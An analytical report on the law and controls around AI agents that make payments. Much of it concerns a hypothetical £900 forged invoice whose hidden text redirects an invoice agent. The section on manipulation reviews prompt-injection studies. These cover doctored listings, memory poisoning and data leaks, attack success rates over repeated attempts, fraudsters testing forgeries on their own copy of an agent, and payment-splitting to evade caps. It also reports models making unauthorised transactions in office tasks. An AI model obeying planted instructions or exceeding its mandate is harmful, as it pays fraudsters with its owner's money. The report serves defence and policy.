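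The comparison is less convincing if the hidden text worked as a command. A bookkeeper might also believe false text stating that the supplier has changed banks. But text telling the agent to ignore its owner's instructions and pay another account replaces the owner's wishes with the fraudster's. A bookkeeper who knowingly took orders from a fraudster would lose authority for being dishonest. Software that obeys a fraudster is not dishonest in any ordinary sense, but it has stopped acting on its owner's behalf. A court would have to decide whether an agent loses its authority because it is dishonest or because it is serving someone else. With human agents, the two have nearly always occurred together.

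Even if the agent lacked actual authority, the bank could rely on its apparent authority. A £900 payment to a new account is unlikely to make a reasonable banker suspicious, given how many payments a bank handles. The bank might not be able to rely on apparent authority if it knew that other customers of the same agent had just reported the same fraud.

The owner of the microbusiness also has an argument that Philipp lacked, because the bank could see the amount and recipient of the payment and the owner knew neither. Philipp knew the amounts and destinations of her payments, so Barclays knew nothing important about them that she did not. In a 1978 Australian case, the judge suggested that a bank should not pay if a reasonable banker would realise that the customer would object if they knew what the bank knows. The Supreme Court discussed this test without deciding whether it was right. The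 test suits a customer who has delegated payments much better than one who gives the instructions in person at a branch.

It is also unsettled whether apparent authority, which in agency law can bind customers to things they never agreed to, is enough for consent under the payment regulations. *Philipp* was about the bank's contract with its customer, while the test in regulation 67 is whether "the payer has given its consent". The US position is clearer because Regulation E refers expressly to actual authority.

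### An agent that is not a person

Software cannot be an agent in the legal sense, because it cannot agree to act for anyone or be held liable for exceeding its authority. A principal is normally responsible for an agent that stays within its remit, and an agent that exceeds its remit becomes responsible itself. In July, Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England, asked in *Growth and regulation* (2026) whether the principal is responsible "at all times" if the agent has no legal personality. If so, he suggested, the AI agent may be more of a tool than an agent, and customers may have to constrain their agents in ways that hold the technology back.

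Treating the agent as a tool leaves much the same difficulty. If the owner's spreadsheet pays the wrong supplier because of a bad formula, the owner has still made the payment, which seems to support the broad reading. But a thief who pays with a stolen card does so without the cardholder's consent. If the hidden text let the fraudster operate the owner's agent remotely, the payment could likewise be unauthorised. The outcome then depends on whether the court thinks the fraudster misled the agent or used it.

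In the Singapore case *Quoine v B2C2*, decided in 2020, a fault on a cryptocurrency platform led automated programs to trade at about 250 times the market price. To decide whether a mistake undid the trades, the Singapore Court of Appeal had to ask what one side knew, and it looked at the knowledge of the person who had written that side's program. By analogy, an English court could also ask what the owner intended when setting up the invoice agent. The owner would have intended it to pay suppliers, which supports the purpose reading. However, the programs in *Quoine* followed fixed rules and always gave the same output for the same input. An agent built on a language model is much less predictable, so its owner's intentions are a poorer guide to what it did.

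A court might also treat the agent provider as the customer's agent, since a company is a legal person. The owner could then sue the provider, but the payment might still count as authorised, because a company that honestly misreads an invoice has made the same kind of mistake as the bookkeeper.

### Why authentication fits delegated payments badly

Strong customer authentication was meant to prevent most of these arguments. For an online payment, the two factors that prove the customer's identity must be linked to a specific amount and payee. The owner's banking app might show a payment of £900 to a named supplier and ask for a fingerprint. The app then produces a code that is valid only for that payment, so it stops working if anyone changes the amount or the account number.

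There is no good moment for this check in a delegated payment. When the owner sets up the mandate, nobody yet knows the amount or the payee, and the owner is absent when the agent pays. A bank could ask for a fingerprint every time, but an owner with 60 invoices a month would then have to approve 60 payments. Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, thinks relying on a human for every action an agent takes is unlikely to be realistic, according to FStech's *Bank of England warns agentic AI could require new regulatory approach*.

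The technical standards behind the rules let banks skip the check in some cases, and some of these exemptions suit agents. A bank can skip it for very small payments, up to about £25, although it must repeat the check after a few of them. If its fraud rates are low enough, it can also skip the check for payments of up to about £440 that it judges safe after a risk analysis. Neither exemption would cover a £900 invoice. The exemption for recurring payments requires the same amount and payee every time, so it works for rent but not for most invoices. Transfers between a customer's own accounts at the same bank are also exempt, so an agent could move spare cash into savings.

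The most useful exemption for an invoice agent is the one for trusted beneficiaries. The owner approves a list of payees once, using strong customer authentication, and the bank can then let payments to those payees through without asking the owner to authenticate again. The agent could pay regular suppliers on its own, but the fraudster's account would not be on the list, so the bank would have to contact the owner unless another exemption applied. If the bank skipped a required check, the owner would bear none of the loss from an unauthorised payment unless the owner had acted fraudulently. But this protection also depends on the payment being unauthorised.

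Banks can also exempt corporate payment systems that consumers cannot use from the normal check, if the FCA is satisfied that these systems are at least as secure as that check. This exemption suits a large company's treasury department better than a microbusiness with an ordinary banking app.

Card payments that the merchant initiates mostly fall outside the requirement once the customer has authenticated the original agreement. That works for a subscription, where the customer knows the merchant, but it is less suitable for an agent that searches the web and buys from a shop its owner has never heard of.

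### How a signed mandate works

Technology companies and card networks are trying to solve the problem by having customers digitally sign their instructions to agents. A digital signature is a code computed from a document with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder of the secret key signed the document and that nobody has altered it since.

Google announced its Agent Payments Protocol in September 2025. In the original version, a customer who is present when the agent shops signs a cart mandate:

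1. The agent finds the goods, and the merchant signs a cart that lists the items and the price.
2. The customer looks at the cart on a trusted screen and signs it with a key stored on their device.
3. A separate payment mandate tells the card network and the card issuer that an agent was involved and whether the customer was present.

This is close to ordinary authentication, because the customer sees the price and the seller. A customer who will be absent instead signs an intent mandate in advance, such as an instruction to buy two concert tickets for no more than £150 as soon as they go on sale. The agent presents the mandate to a merchant, which can ask the customer to confirm the purchase if the instruction is unclear.

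Mastercard introduced Verifiable Intent, which it developed with Google, in March 2026. It links up to three signed records. The card issuer signs a credential that connects a key to the cardholder. The cardholder uses that key to sign an instruction that sets limits and identifies the agent's own key. When the agent buys something, it signs the details of the purchase. Anyone checking the records can trace the purchase back to the cardholder and compare it with the limits. The merchant and the card network each see only the parts they need.

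| Signed record | Who signs it | What a bank can check later |
|---|---|---|
| Google's cart mandate | The merchant, then the customer | The customer approved these goods at this price |
| Google's intent mandate | The customer | The customer set these conditions in advance |
| Mastercard's card credential | The card issuer | This key belongs to this cardholder |
| Mastercard's customer instruction | The cardholder | The cardholder gave this agent these limits |
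| Mastercard's purchase record | The agent | This agent made this purchase, and it was within the limits |

With these records, a bank could separate a customer who regrets a purchase from one whose agent broke its instructions.

### What a signature proves in the invoice case

Both systems deal mainly with purchases from merchants, but a similar record could accompany a bank transfer. Suppose the owner signs a mandate for routine supplier invoices below £1,000, valid until the end of the year, and the agent signs the £900 payment. The bank can check that the owner signed the mandate, that it has not expired, that the right agent sent the order and that the amount is under the limit, but the fraudulent payment passes all four checks.

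The signatures do not show whether the invoice was genuine or why the agent chose that account, and they do not define "routine" in a way a computer can test. They could weaken the owner's position, because the bank would have excellent evidence that the owner had agreed to a loosely worded mandate. The parties would then argue about whether the limits reading or the purpose reading applies, rather than about missing evidence.

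If the signed mandate listed the suppliers' account numbers, the £900 payment would break an explicit limit that the bank could check automatically, so it would be unauthorised on the limits reading as well as the purpose reading. The owner would have to approve each new supplier and each genuine change of account, but this is far less work than approving every invoice.

A fraudster could still try to persuade the owner to add a false account to the list. If that worked, the owner would have a much better claim under the compulsory reimbursement scheme, because the fraudster would have deceived the owner rather than the agent. The list would therefore help the owner even when it failed to stop the fraud.

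Suppliers could also sign their invoices, as merchants sign carts in Google's protocol. The agent would reject new bank details without the supplier's signature. This works only if the agent already has a record of which key belongs to the supplier, since a fraudster can sign a forged invoice with their own key.

### The reforms under way

In question 15 of its July consultation, the UK government asks how the payment rules should adapt to agents. It is also considering which of those rules should stay in legislation and which should move to the FCA's rulebook. It expects to keep key definitions in legislation and may keep important consumer rights there too, while authentication is already due to move to the FCA. The FCA could therefore end up deciding how customers prove consent under a definition set by ministers.

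A less prominent proposal in the same consultation might help the invoice owner more. The planned right of access for variable recurring payments could require a bank to let a licensed initiator lodge a customer's mandate for a series of payments with it. The bank could then check each payment against the mandate. The mandate's limits would also become part of the procedure agreed with the bank, which would remove much of the doubt about how regulation 67 applies to a limit that exists only in an agent's settings.

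A separate Treasury plan for AI in financial services gives "high" priority to a trust framework for agentic payments, according to Pinsent Masons. The Treasury wants clear legal responsibility when agents transact, standard ways to identify them, and technical standards that work across different systems. Industry would lead on the standards, with legislation where necessary.

Mills makes a similar proposal in the fifth recommendation of his review. He wants the FCA to consider leading work on a framework with minimum conditions for agents, including mandates that firms can verify and that state their scope, their limits and how the customer can revoke them. An annex to the review argues that firms should be able to check an agent's authority in real time without asking the customer to authenticate again. The test would be whether the action falls within a "valid, live and properly scoped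 delegation of authority". This test is close to the limits reading, so it would settle the £1,400 invoice more easily than the £900 fraud.

Mills considers four ways to build the framework: a protocol designed for agents, standards developed through the FCA's work on open finance, an international agreement, or a protocol covering the whole economy. He recommends the open finance route, which would extend open banking's data sharing to products such as savings and insurance. He accepts that it may develop more slowly than the agents. The FCA's chief data, information and intelligence officer took up the subject in an October speech, *Building the future of finance in the age of AI* (Rusu, 2026). The framework for agentic finance that PYMNTS reported after the speech includes delegated authority, the part most relevant to consent.

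None of these proposals yet includes a rule on whether a payment that stays within its limits but goes to a fraudster is authorised. The government could declare such payments unauthorised, or treat them as authorised and extend the reimbursement scheme to payments made by deceived agents. Either approach would protect the owner, but different firms would bear the cost. If the payment were unauthorised, the owner's bank would normally refund the full £900, with no cap on larger losses, and the firm that opened the fraudster's account would owe nothing. Under an extended scheme, that firm would owe its usual half of the refund, which would keep some pressure on it to prevent fraud.

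## How easily payment agents are manipulated

Current AI models from the leading laboratories resist most hidden instructions that testers plant. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report on a model released in September, reports that an attacker has an 8.5% chance of success after 15 attempts, compared with 27.0% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. People can also lose money through an agent in other ways, but researchers have tested these less, and most of the figures come from simulations, not from customers' accounts.

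### Manipulation, theft and plain error

In the invoice case, the fraudster planted an instruction in a document that the agent had to read. A web page or product listing would work equally well. *SoK* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of security in agentic commerce, adds that an agent with long-term memory may store planted text and act on it in later sessions. The invoice agent could then record the fraudster's account as the supplier's and pay the next genuine invoice into it too.

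Unlike a hidden command, false information doesn't tell the agent to do anything, so a filter that strips out such commands wouldn't catch it. If a fake shop advertises shoes for £120, an agent that buys them is following its owner's instructions but relying on wrong facts.

An agent may also deal with another agent that bargains better. A seller's agent might get the buyer's agent to reveal its budget and then raise the price, perhaps without lying.

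In other cases, nobody influences the agent's decision. A criminal who steals a customer's login from an agent can make payments directly. An agent can also make a mistake, such as paying the same invoice twice.

The cause of a bad payment affects who bears the loss. The table gives the likely outcome in the UK when the customer had not approved that specific payment. The customer might also have a contract claim against the agent provider.

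| What goes wrong | Bank transfer | Card payment |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden text redirects the agent | The customer probably bears the loss | The merchant's side refunds if nothing arrives |
| A fake shop deceives the agent | The customer probably bears the loss | The merchant's side refunds if nothing arrives |
| Another agent talks up the price | The customer bears the loss | The customer bears the loss if the goods match their description |
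| A criminal uses a stolen login | The bank refunds, unless the customer was grossly negligent | The card issuer refunds, with few exceptions |
| The agent makes a mistake | The customer, unless the payment broke a limit agreed with the bank | Usually the customer |

Hidden text and fake shops are hard to catch with spending rules because they deceive the agent before those rules apply. In *SoK*, a separate survey of payments between agents on blockchains, Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2026) divide a payment into four stages. The agent discovers what it has to pay and to whom, then the system authorises the payment, executes it and accounts for it. Budgets and approval rules apply at the authorisation stage, by which time a deceived agent has already put the wrong payee in the order. Zhang and colleagues call one of the resulting problems "misuse under valid authorization", a term that fits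 the £900 invoice.

### A shopping agent and a doctored listing

In *Whispers of Wealth*, Debi, Zhu and Sen Gupta (2026) attacked a working shopping system they had built on Google's Agent Payments Protocol, which relies on signed mandates. The system's four agents all ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model from 2025. In every trial the shopper asked for outdoor basketball shoes.

In ten trials with honest listings, the system never ranked an irrelevant product first. After the researchers added hidden instructions to one product's description, the system ranked that product first in all ten trials. In six of them, the ranking clearly contradicted the shopper's preferences, such as for a particular brand.

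The researchers also posed as an ordinary user and tried to make the system disclose another customer's data. It did so in two of ten trials and made a partial attempt in three more. Such a leak could give a criminal the information needed to make payments without the agent.

Ten trials are too few to estimate a success rate precisely. Ten successes are consistent with a true rate as low as about 70%, and two successes with a rate anywhere from about 3% to 56%. The listings experiment also measured the agent's recommendations, not purchases. In the version of the protocol used in the experiment, the shopper approves the cart before paying, so a shopper who had asked for a particular brand might well notice the wrong shoes, but one who had signed an instruction in advance would not be there to check the cart.

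The attacks left the protocol's signatures intact, so a bank that checked them would have found nothing wrong. Debi and colleagues recommend filtering the text that agents read and having separate software check any use of sensitive data. They did not test either defence, so the study doesn't show how much either would help.

### Agents that bargain with each other

An agent can waste its owner's money even when no criminal is involved. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine AI models bargain with one another over 50 real products, including electronics, vehicles and property. Each model played both buyer and seller. The seller knew the estimated wholesale cost, and the buyer had a budget and an instruction to reject any deal above it. Budgets ranged from 20% below the wholesale cost to 20% above the retail price.

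Buyers using GPT-4o-mini agreed to pay more than their budget in 0.4% of cases, compared with 2% to 3% for three stronger OpenAI models and 11.8% for Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from Alibaba. This happened only when the budget was below the retail price and the buyer often needed to walk away.

Generous budgets also led some buyers to overpay. Buyers often revealed their budget when the seller asked, although they were instructed to do so only if necessary. Sellers then moved their price towards that figure, and some buyers accepted prices above retail. An agent with a £1,200 limit might pay £1,150 for a laptop that retails at £1,000. The customer would have no obvious claim, because the laptop would arrive as described. The stronger models in the study avoided this mistake, but buyers generally bargained less hard when they had more to spend.

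A weak agent also gets a worse deal when it bargains with a strong one. When Zhu and colleagues gave the buyer a weaker model and the seller DeepSeek-R1, one of the strongest bargainers, the buyer paid 1% to 2% more than when both sides used DeepSeek-R1. On a £900 purchase, that is at most £18, which few customers would notice, let alone dispute. A weak seller lost more, earning 7% to 14% less.

All nine models date from 2025 or earlier, and GPT-3.5, among the worst performers, was already old when the study appeared, so the exact rates are a poor guide to agents built on current models. In a newer test of a related weakness, OpenAI used a simulated message board filled with messages that urged the model to behave improperly, for example by disclosing private information. GPT-5.6 Sol followed the messages in 52% of runs, and GPT-6 Astra did not follow them in any. OpenAI had revised the test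 repeatedly to provoke this behaviour, so the 52% does not describe normal use. The test also did not involve haggling, and a model that ignores improper requests may still be a poor negotiator.

### Transactions the user did not authorise

OpenAI also measured how often its models caused harm while doing ordinary office work. It gave them tasks in realistic email, browsing, sales and project management software, with ambiguous instructions, similar-looking records and complicated permissions. Each task could be completed safely. When the models had no further guidance, unauthorised transactions were the most common type of failure for all four that OpenAI compared.

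OpenAI then gave the models a confirmation policy, which tells them when to stop and get the user's approval, for example before a purchase. ChatGPT and OpenAI's other products apply such a policy by default.

| Model | Unauthorised transactions without the policy | With the policy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 33.5% | 5.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 24.6% | 4.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 38.0% | 7.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 6.8% | 4.3% |

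The policy improved the older models' performance about as much as upgrading to a new generation would have. GPT-5.6 Terra with the policy did better than GPT-6 Astra without it, and almost as well as Astra with it.

OpenAI chose the tasks to be difficult, so these percentages do not mean that an agent gets one payment in 23 wrong. Comparing the two columns is more informative. A confirmation policy hands the decision back to a person, but it relies on the model to detect when confirmation is needed, which may explain some of the remaining failures.

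### Hidden instructions and repeated attempts

Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems against attacks, provides the best available comparison of how well models resist hidden instructions. It collected 1,810 attacks from its testing arenas in the first months of 2026. The attacks are hidden in material that an agent reads while coding, using tools or operating a computer, and the attackers' goals include data theft and unauthorised financial transactions. For GPT-6 Astra, the chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds is 8.5%, averaged across the scenarios.

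Anthropic's models have scored better on Gray Swan's tests. The Decoder reports that attackers succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in 2.0% of cases after 15 attempts, compared with 5.5% for Opus 4.8. It also reports that no attacks worked in a separate test of 129 browser scenarios. In September, Anthropic described Claude Mythos 5.1 as its most robust model yet on the outside benchmark. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published later that month, reports results similar to or better than Opus 5's on every prompt injection test, but also says the model is more likely than its predecessors to follow some malicious instructions.

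The gap between 2.0% and 8.5% does not reliably rank the two companies, since each published its own results and may have used different safeguards or attacks. The improvement within each company's own range of models is better evidence. Cheaper models have improved too, which matters for an invoice agent that costs its owner £10 a month. *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports such an improvement for Claude Haiku 5.5, a model designed for quick, repetitive work.

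A low success rate is less reassuring when an attacker can easily make many attempts. If every attempt has the same independent chance of success, *p*, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. On that assumption, a success rate of 8.5% after 15 attempts corresponds to about 0.6% for a single attempt, and an attacker who tried 100 times would have a 45% chance of succeeding at least once. For the model with a rate of 2.0% after 15 attempts, the chance after 100 attempts would be 13%.

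Real attempts are not independent, however. VentureBeat describes Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.6, a February 2026 model that newer ones have since overtaken. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. If attempts were independent, the attacker would have had a 99% chance of succeeding within 25 tries, but the measured success rate was only 78.6% after 200. Attempts must therefore have succeeded quickly in some scenarios and failed repeatedly in others. Extra safeguards reduced the rate after 200 attempts to 57.1%.

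The same model resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment, so an agent's resistance depends on where it works as well as on its model. This may be another reason to distrust agents that log in with the customer's password, because they often have to use a bank's website much as a person would. The later result for Opus 5 in a browser suggests that this gap has narrowed.

OpenAI also tests its models with GPT-Red, an automated attacker trained to find weaknesses. In these tests, the share of indirect attacks that the model resisted rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, so the failure rate fell from about one in 27 to one in 480. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) explains that the company built the attacker partly because its latest models already did so well on common tests that the results revealed little. But OpenAI also uses this approach to train its models, so attacks by outsiders are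 a better indication of how a model would cope with unfamiliar methods.

Even Gray Swan's figures may make agents look safer than they are. Its attacks were several months old when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, whereas a fraudster can write new ones for the agent they want to fool. They can subscribe to that agent and test forged invoices on their own copy until one works, perhaps after 200 attempts, before emailing it to a stranger who uses the same agent.

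GPT-5.6 resisted attacks typed directly into a chat better than attacks that arrived through tools and outside content, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026). A forged invoice would reach a payment agent the second way. In December 2025, OpenAI warned that such attacks on its browser agent were unlikely to disappear soon, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Steps Up Security as ChatGPT Atlas Faces Ongoing Prompt Injection Threats* (2025). Success rates have fallen a long way since then, but they have not reached zero on Gray Swan's tests.

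### Real cases and missing loss data

The clearest real case so far involves false information and a chatbot that could not make payments. Russell & Bromley, a British shoe brand, went into administration in January 2026. The retailer Next bought the brand, and its website came down. Fraudsters set up copycat shops to target customers still searching for it. In June, the scam-checking service Ask Silver found that ChatGPT was including some of these shops in its answers to shopping questions, according to RUSI.

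Customers who trusted those answers still had to visit the shop and pay, so each had a chance to notice something odd. Because the customers themselves were deceived, those who paid by transfer to a UK account could claim under the compulsory reimbursement scheme. They probably could not have claimed if an unsupervised agent had bought the shoes.

The case shows that a widely used AI system can refer customers to a fake shop, but not how many people paid or how much they lost. The invoice fraud, the standard example of a deceived payment agent, is hypothetical.

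Very little data exists on how much customers have lost through manipulated agents. Report Fraud, the UK's national reporting service, recorded a 370% increase in 2025–26 in reports that identified AI as an enabler of the fraud. These reports could involve cloned voices or fake photographs, so the increase doesn't show how often agents were deceived. Mao and colleagues list the evidence for 12 ways an attack on an agent could cause financial harm, but they count confirmed incidents together with laboratory demonstrations and describe three of the ways as more speculative than the rest. Their survey focuses on blockchains and software interfaces and mostly leaves out traditional payment systems. An insurer setting a premium for an invoice agent that pays by bank transfer would therefore have few figures to use.

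Losses may also be hard to recognise. The microbusiness owner's bank statement would show a £900 transfer made through the owner's login or licensed provider. Even if the bank recorded the fraud, it might not know that an agent had read the invoice. A customer whose agent bought an overpriced laptop may not realise that anything went wrong, so the loss might never be recorded.

### An agent compared with a deceived bookkeeper

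Agents that are sometimes fooled could still be safer than people. The UK's figures on scam payments cannot show whether they are, because they count only successful frauds, while the laboratories report successful attacks as a share of all attempts. A fair comparison would require knowing how many forged invoices bookkeepers receive and reject, and rejected invoices mostly go unreported.

The success rate alone would not settle the comparison, as an invented example shows. Suppose a bookkeeper pays one forged invoice in 50 and an agent pays one in 500. A fraudster sends a £900 forgery to 10,000 businesses. If they all employ bookkeepers, about 200 pay and the fraudster collects £180,000. If they all use agents that fail independently, about 20 pay and the fraudster collects £18,000.

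Copies of one agent tend to be fooled by the same forgeries, because they run the same model and read the same text. At the extreme, a forgery that fools one copy fools all 10,000 and brings in £9m, and one that fails brings in nothing. A fraudster who picked forgeries at random would average £18,000 a campaign, but one who first tested forgeries on their own copy of the agent would send only one that worked. The agent could therefore lose 50 times as much as the bookkeeper, even though it is ten times harder to fool.

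The true loss would probably be smaller. Copies of an agent differ in their settings, permissions and the records they can consult, and a language model can respond differently to the same text. In the study of Google's protocol, the doctored listing worked in every trial, but the attempt to extract another customer's data worked in only two out of ten. A trick with that success rate would fool about 2,000 of the 10,000 agents and collect £1.8m, still ten times what the bookkeepers would have lost.

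After a fraud, a single update can protect every copy of an agent, while warning 10,000 bookkeepers takes time and some will forget the warning. But if no owner discovers the fraud until a supplier complains that an invoice is 30 days overdue, the update will come long after the fraudster has emptied the account.

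## Whether limits, delays and payee checks can contain the loss

A spending limit caps how much a deceived agent can lose, whatever trick the fraudster used. A bank can apply it without knowing why the agent chose to pay, so it works on software at least as well as on people. But a limit must allow genuine payments, and a fraudster can ask for an amount below it. The £900 invoice is under the owner's £1,000 limit, so only a check on the payee is likely to stop it.

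### The most a customer can lose

Suppose a shopping agent can spend up to £200 a payment and make 30 payments an hour, and its owner takes six hours to notice a problem. The agent could make 180 payments in that time and lose £36,000. In general, if *c* is the cap on each payment, *r* is the number of payments an hour and *t* is the number of hours until someone stops the agent, the loss is at most *c* × *r* × *t*. A budget *B* for the whole period sets a second ceiling, and the lower ceiling applies:

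maximum loss = min(*B*, *c* × *r* × *t*)

With a monthly budget of £1,000, the owner can lose at most £1,000. The agent would use up that budget in about ten minutes, so noticing the fraud after three hours instead of six would not reduce the loss. Without a budget, noticing the fraud three hours sooner would save up to £18,000.

The formula assumes that the budget does not renew during the attack. If the attack began late on 31 January and continued into February, the agent could spend two months' budgets, and the customer could lose £2,000. The account balance also limits the loss, unless the customer has an overdraft.

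Budgets protect a shopper better than a business. A business that pays 60 invoices a month, averaging £800, needs a monthly budget of at least £48,000. Several forged invoices for £900 each could fit within it.

### The £900 invoice and each control

The table shows how the main controls would work if hidden text told the agent to pay a fraudster's account.

| Control | Does it work when software pays? | What happens to the £900 payment |
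|---|---|---|
| £1,000 cap on each payment | Yes | It goes through |
| Monthly budget | Yes, if it is close to normal spending | It goes through unless the agent has used up the budget |
| Recurring permission for one supplier | Yes | The bank rejects it |
| Approved-payee list | Yes, if the agent can't change the list | The bank asks the owner first |
| Name check | Only if a mismatch stops the payment | It stops if the agent uses the name in the owner's records |
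| Cooling-off period for new payees | Only if someone uses the time to check | It goes through late unless the owner intervenes |
| Hold of up to 72 hours | Yes, if the bank suspects fraud and reaches the owner | It probably goes through unless there is another warning sign |

### Limits tied to one payee

Variable recurring payments are a series of bank transfers that a licensed firm can start under a single permission. Open Banking's *Variable Recurring Payments* (2026), the UK technical standard, requires the permission to name the payee and the payee's account, cap each payment and the total for a period such as a day or month, and state any expiry date. The customer approves these terms once, using strong customer authentication. The bank must then reject any payment outside them.

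The owner could, for example, let the agent pay a packaging supplier up to £1,000 at a time and £3,000 a month. If hidden text supplied a different account number, the bank would reject the payment even if the amount was within both limits. Because the bank applies the rule, the check works even if the text completely fools the agent.

The customer can withdraw the permission through the licensed firm, which then notifies the bank, according to Open Banking's *Variable Recurring Payments / Sweeping FAQs*. Switching an agent off in its own settings does not notify the bank. The customer can also withdraw access at the bank, which is safer if the agent or its provider is the problem.

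These permissions suit an agent that pays regular suppliers. They are much less useful for a shopping agent, because the seller may not be known until the purchase. They are also new for payments to businesses. An industry scheme called the UK Payments Initiative launched on 2 June, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *UK Payments Initiative* (2026). The FCA listed utility bills, financial services and payments to government among the low-risk uses that would come first. Payments to a microbusiness's suppliers are not on that list, so the owner may have to wait.

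### Checking the name on the account

Confirmation of Payee is a UK service that compares the name a payer enters with the name on the receiving account. The receiving bank replies that the names match, nearly match or do not match. Firms carry out more than 2 million of these checks a day, and the service covers over 99% of Faster Payments, according to the Payment Systems Regulator's *Fraud prevention is key during International Fraud Awareness Week*.

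When a payee check finds a mismatch, a person sees a warning and can still choose to pay. For an agent, the provider has to decide in advance what happens after a mismatch. The safest rule is to stop the payment and ask the owner. If the model can decide for itself whether the mismatch matters, hidden text could mislead it into paying, for example with a statement that a finance company now collects the supplier's money.

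The agent also has to take the supplier's name from the owner's own records. If it copies both the name and the account number from the forged invoice, the fraudster can supply the account holder's true name and the check will report a match. Even with the name from the owner's records, the check could fail if the fraudster had opened an account in a name very like the supplier's.

An approved-payee list avoids this weakness by comparing account numbers, as does a rule that stops any payment to a regular supplier whose account number has changed. The owner should confirm any change by calling a phone number already on file, because the one on the invoice might be the fraudster's.

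### Delaying a payment

A cooling-off period is a fixed delay after a risky change, such as adding a payee. It gives a human victim time to have doubts or talk to a friend, but an agent that rereads a fraudulent invoice the next morning will probably reach the same conclusion. The delay can still help if other victims report the payee's account in the meantime, or if the bank alerts the owner by phone. The owner may never see an alert sent to an inbox that the agent manages.

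The UK's power to hold suspicious transfers is more selective. The FCA's *Guidance for firms that enables a risk-based approach to payments* (2024) explains that a bank that receives an order on a Monday has until the end of Tuesday to establish reasonable grounds to suspect fraud, and can then hold the payment until the end of Friday. Faster Payments usually arrive almost immediately, so in practice the bank has to notice the problem before it sends the money.

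The power applies when the suspected fraudster is someone other than the payer. Unlike the compulsory reimbursement scheme, it does not require the fraudster to have deceived a consumer, so a bank can use it when the fraudster deceived only an agent. It also covers payments started through open banking, but not card payments started by the merchant.

The bank would struggle to find grounds for suspicion with the £900 invoice. Under the guidance, suspicion requires an objective factual basis, and an unusual payment is not necessarily suspicious. A new account for a regular supplier is a reason to look further, but a failed name check or a report from another victim would give the bank much stronger grounds.

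The bank may use the delay only to contact the payer or others who can help, such as the police or the receiving bank, and it must release the payment as soon as it is satisfied. It must tell the payer about the hold by the end of the next business day, but it does not have to tell the licensed firm that started the payment. An agent waiting for confirmation could therefore treat the payment as failed and send it again, perhaps from another account.

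A bank that delays a genuine payment must cover any interest and charges that result directly, including a supplier's late fee. It does not have to cover wider losses, such as a sale the owner lost because the supplier refused to deliver until it was paid.

### What delays and checks did to human fraud

There is no good estimate of how much limits or delays alone reduce fraud. UK banks introduced payment holds, targeted warnings and better monitoring at around the same time as compulsory reimbursement, and Frontier Economics evaluated the combined effect. The five firms with the highest rates of outgoing fraud cut those rates by 43% to 88%. Among the five with the lowest rates, changes ranged from a 36% fall to a 64% rise. This suggests that controls on outgoing payments can greatly reduce fraud at firms that start with high rates, but it doesn't show which controls caused the reduction.

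The same problem affects name checks. The largest banking groups introduced them from 2020, well before the period the evaluators studied, so most of any benefit had probably already appeared. The Payment Systems Regulator credits the checks with helping to prevent fraud, but its figures count the checks firms make and don't measure how many frauds they stop.

There is better evidence for acting before the money leaves. Banks recovered only 16% of the value of reimbursable claims after the payment. At that rate, the firms would recover £144 of the £900 fraud.

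Some banks told the evaluators that they had moved from simple value thresholds towards interventions that depend on the type of scam and the customer. This fits the invoice case, where the amount is the least suspicious part of the payment.

The main drawback is false alarms. Before the hold power began, the Treasury forecast that about 0.12% of payments would raise a fraud alert, within a range of 0.04% to 0.24%. The forecast appears in *The Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024* (2024), an opinion by the Regulatory Policy Committee (RPC), which checks the government's impact assessments. According to UK Finance, one in 10,188 Faster Payments in 2021 was an APP scam, or about 0.01%. On those figures, even if the alerts caught every scam, only about one in 12 would flag a real one.

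The alerts may still be worthwhile. If each one led to a £5 phone call (an invented figure), a bank would spend about £60 on calls for each scam it found, which would easily be justified by stopping a £900 fraud. The Treasury's central forecast was that the power would save firms £9.3m a year, excluding most of their costs of using it.

Agents could cause more false alarms. Freshfields' *Agentic AI in the payments chain* (2026) points out that many fraud systems react to a rapid series of payments, and a legitimate agent might pay a month's invoices that way. If agents' payments raised ten times as many alerts and the share of payments that were scams stayed the same, the bank would spend about £600 on calls for each fraud and have little reason to investigate a £900 payment. Freshfields suggests giving fraud systems more information, such as the agent's identity and the customer's original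 instruction.

The controls do not seem to have seriously harmed genuine customers so far. Frontier Economics found that they had added friction, mainly for riskier payments, but saw no clear evidence that people used Faster Payments less. Evidence from one open banking provider suggested that extra approval screens might cause some customers to abandon a payment, though its overall completion rate was broadly stable. The Regulatory Policy Committee noted that delays may hurt small businesses more than large ones.

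### How limits fail

An agent can get round a cap on each payment by splitting a large payment into smaller ones. If the cap is £1,000, a fraudster who wants £4,500 can use hidden text to tell the agent to make five payments of £900. A daily or monthly budget limits the total, if it counts payments to different accounts together.

Budgets fail in a similar way when a customer has several agents. A business might use one agent for invoices, one for travel and one for advertising, each with a budget of £1,000. A malicious email that reached all three could cost the business £3,000. The bank can prevent this by setting a combined limit for the account, but if the agents draw on accounts at different banks, no single bank sees the total.

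A limit offers no protection if the agent can raise it. An agent that logs in as the customer may be able to change the limit from £1,000 to £10,000. The bank can require a second factor for that change, such as a code sent by text message, but some customers also let their agents read their messages. A safer design requires something the agent cannot supply, such as the customer's fingerprint, and delays any increase for a day. Reductions can take effect immediately, since a fraudster gains nothing from a lower limit.

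Human approval is the usual solution to these problems, but it works only if the person reads the request. Suppose the owner approves all 60 invoices each month and one invoice in 1,000 is a successful forgery, as in the earlier example. The owner would see one forgery about every 17 months, after approving 999 genuine invoices, and would probably not still be reading carefully by then.

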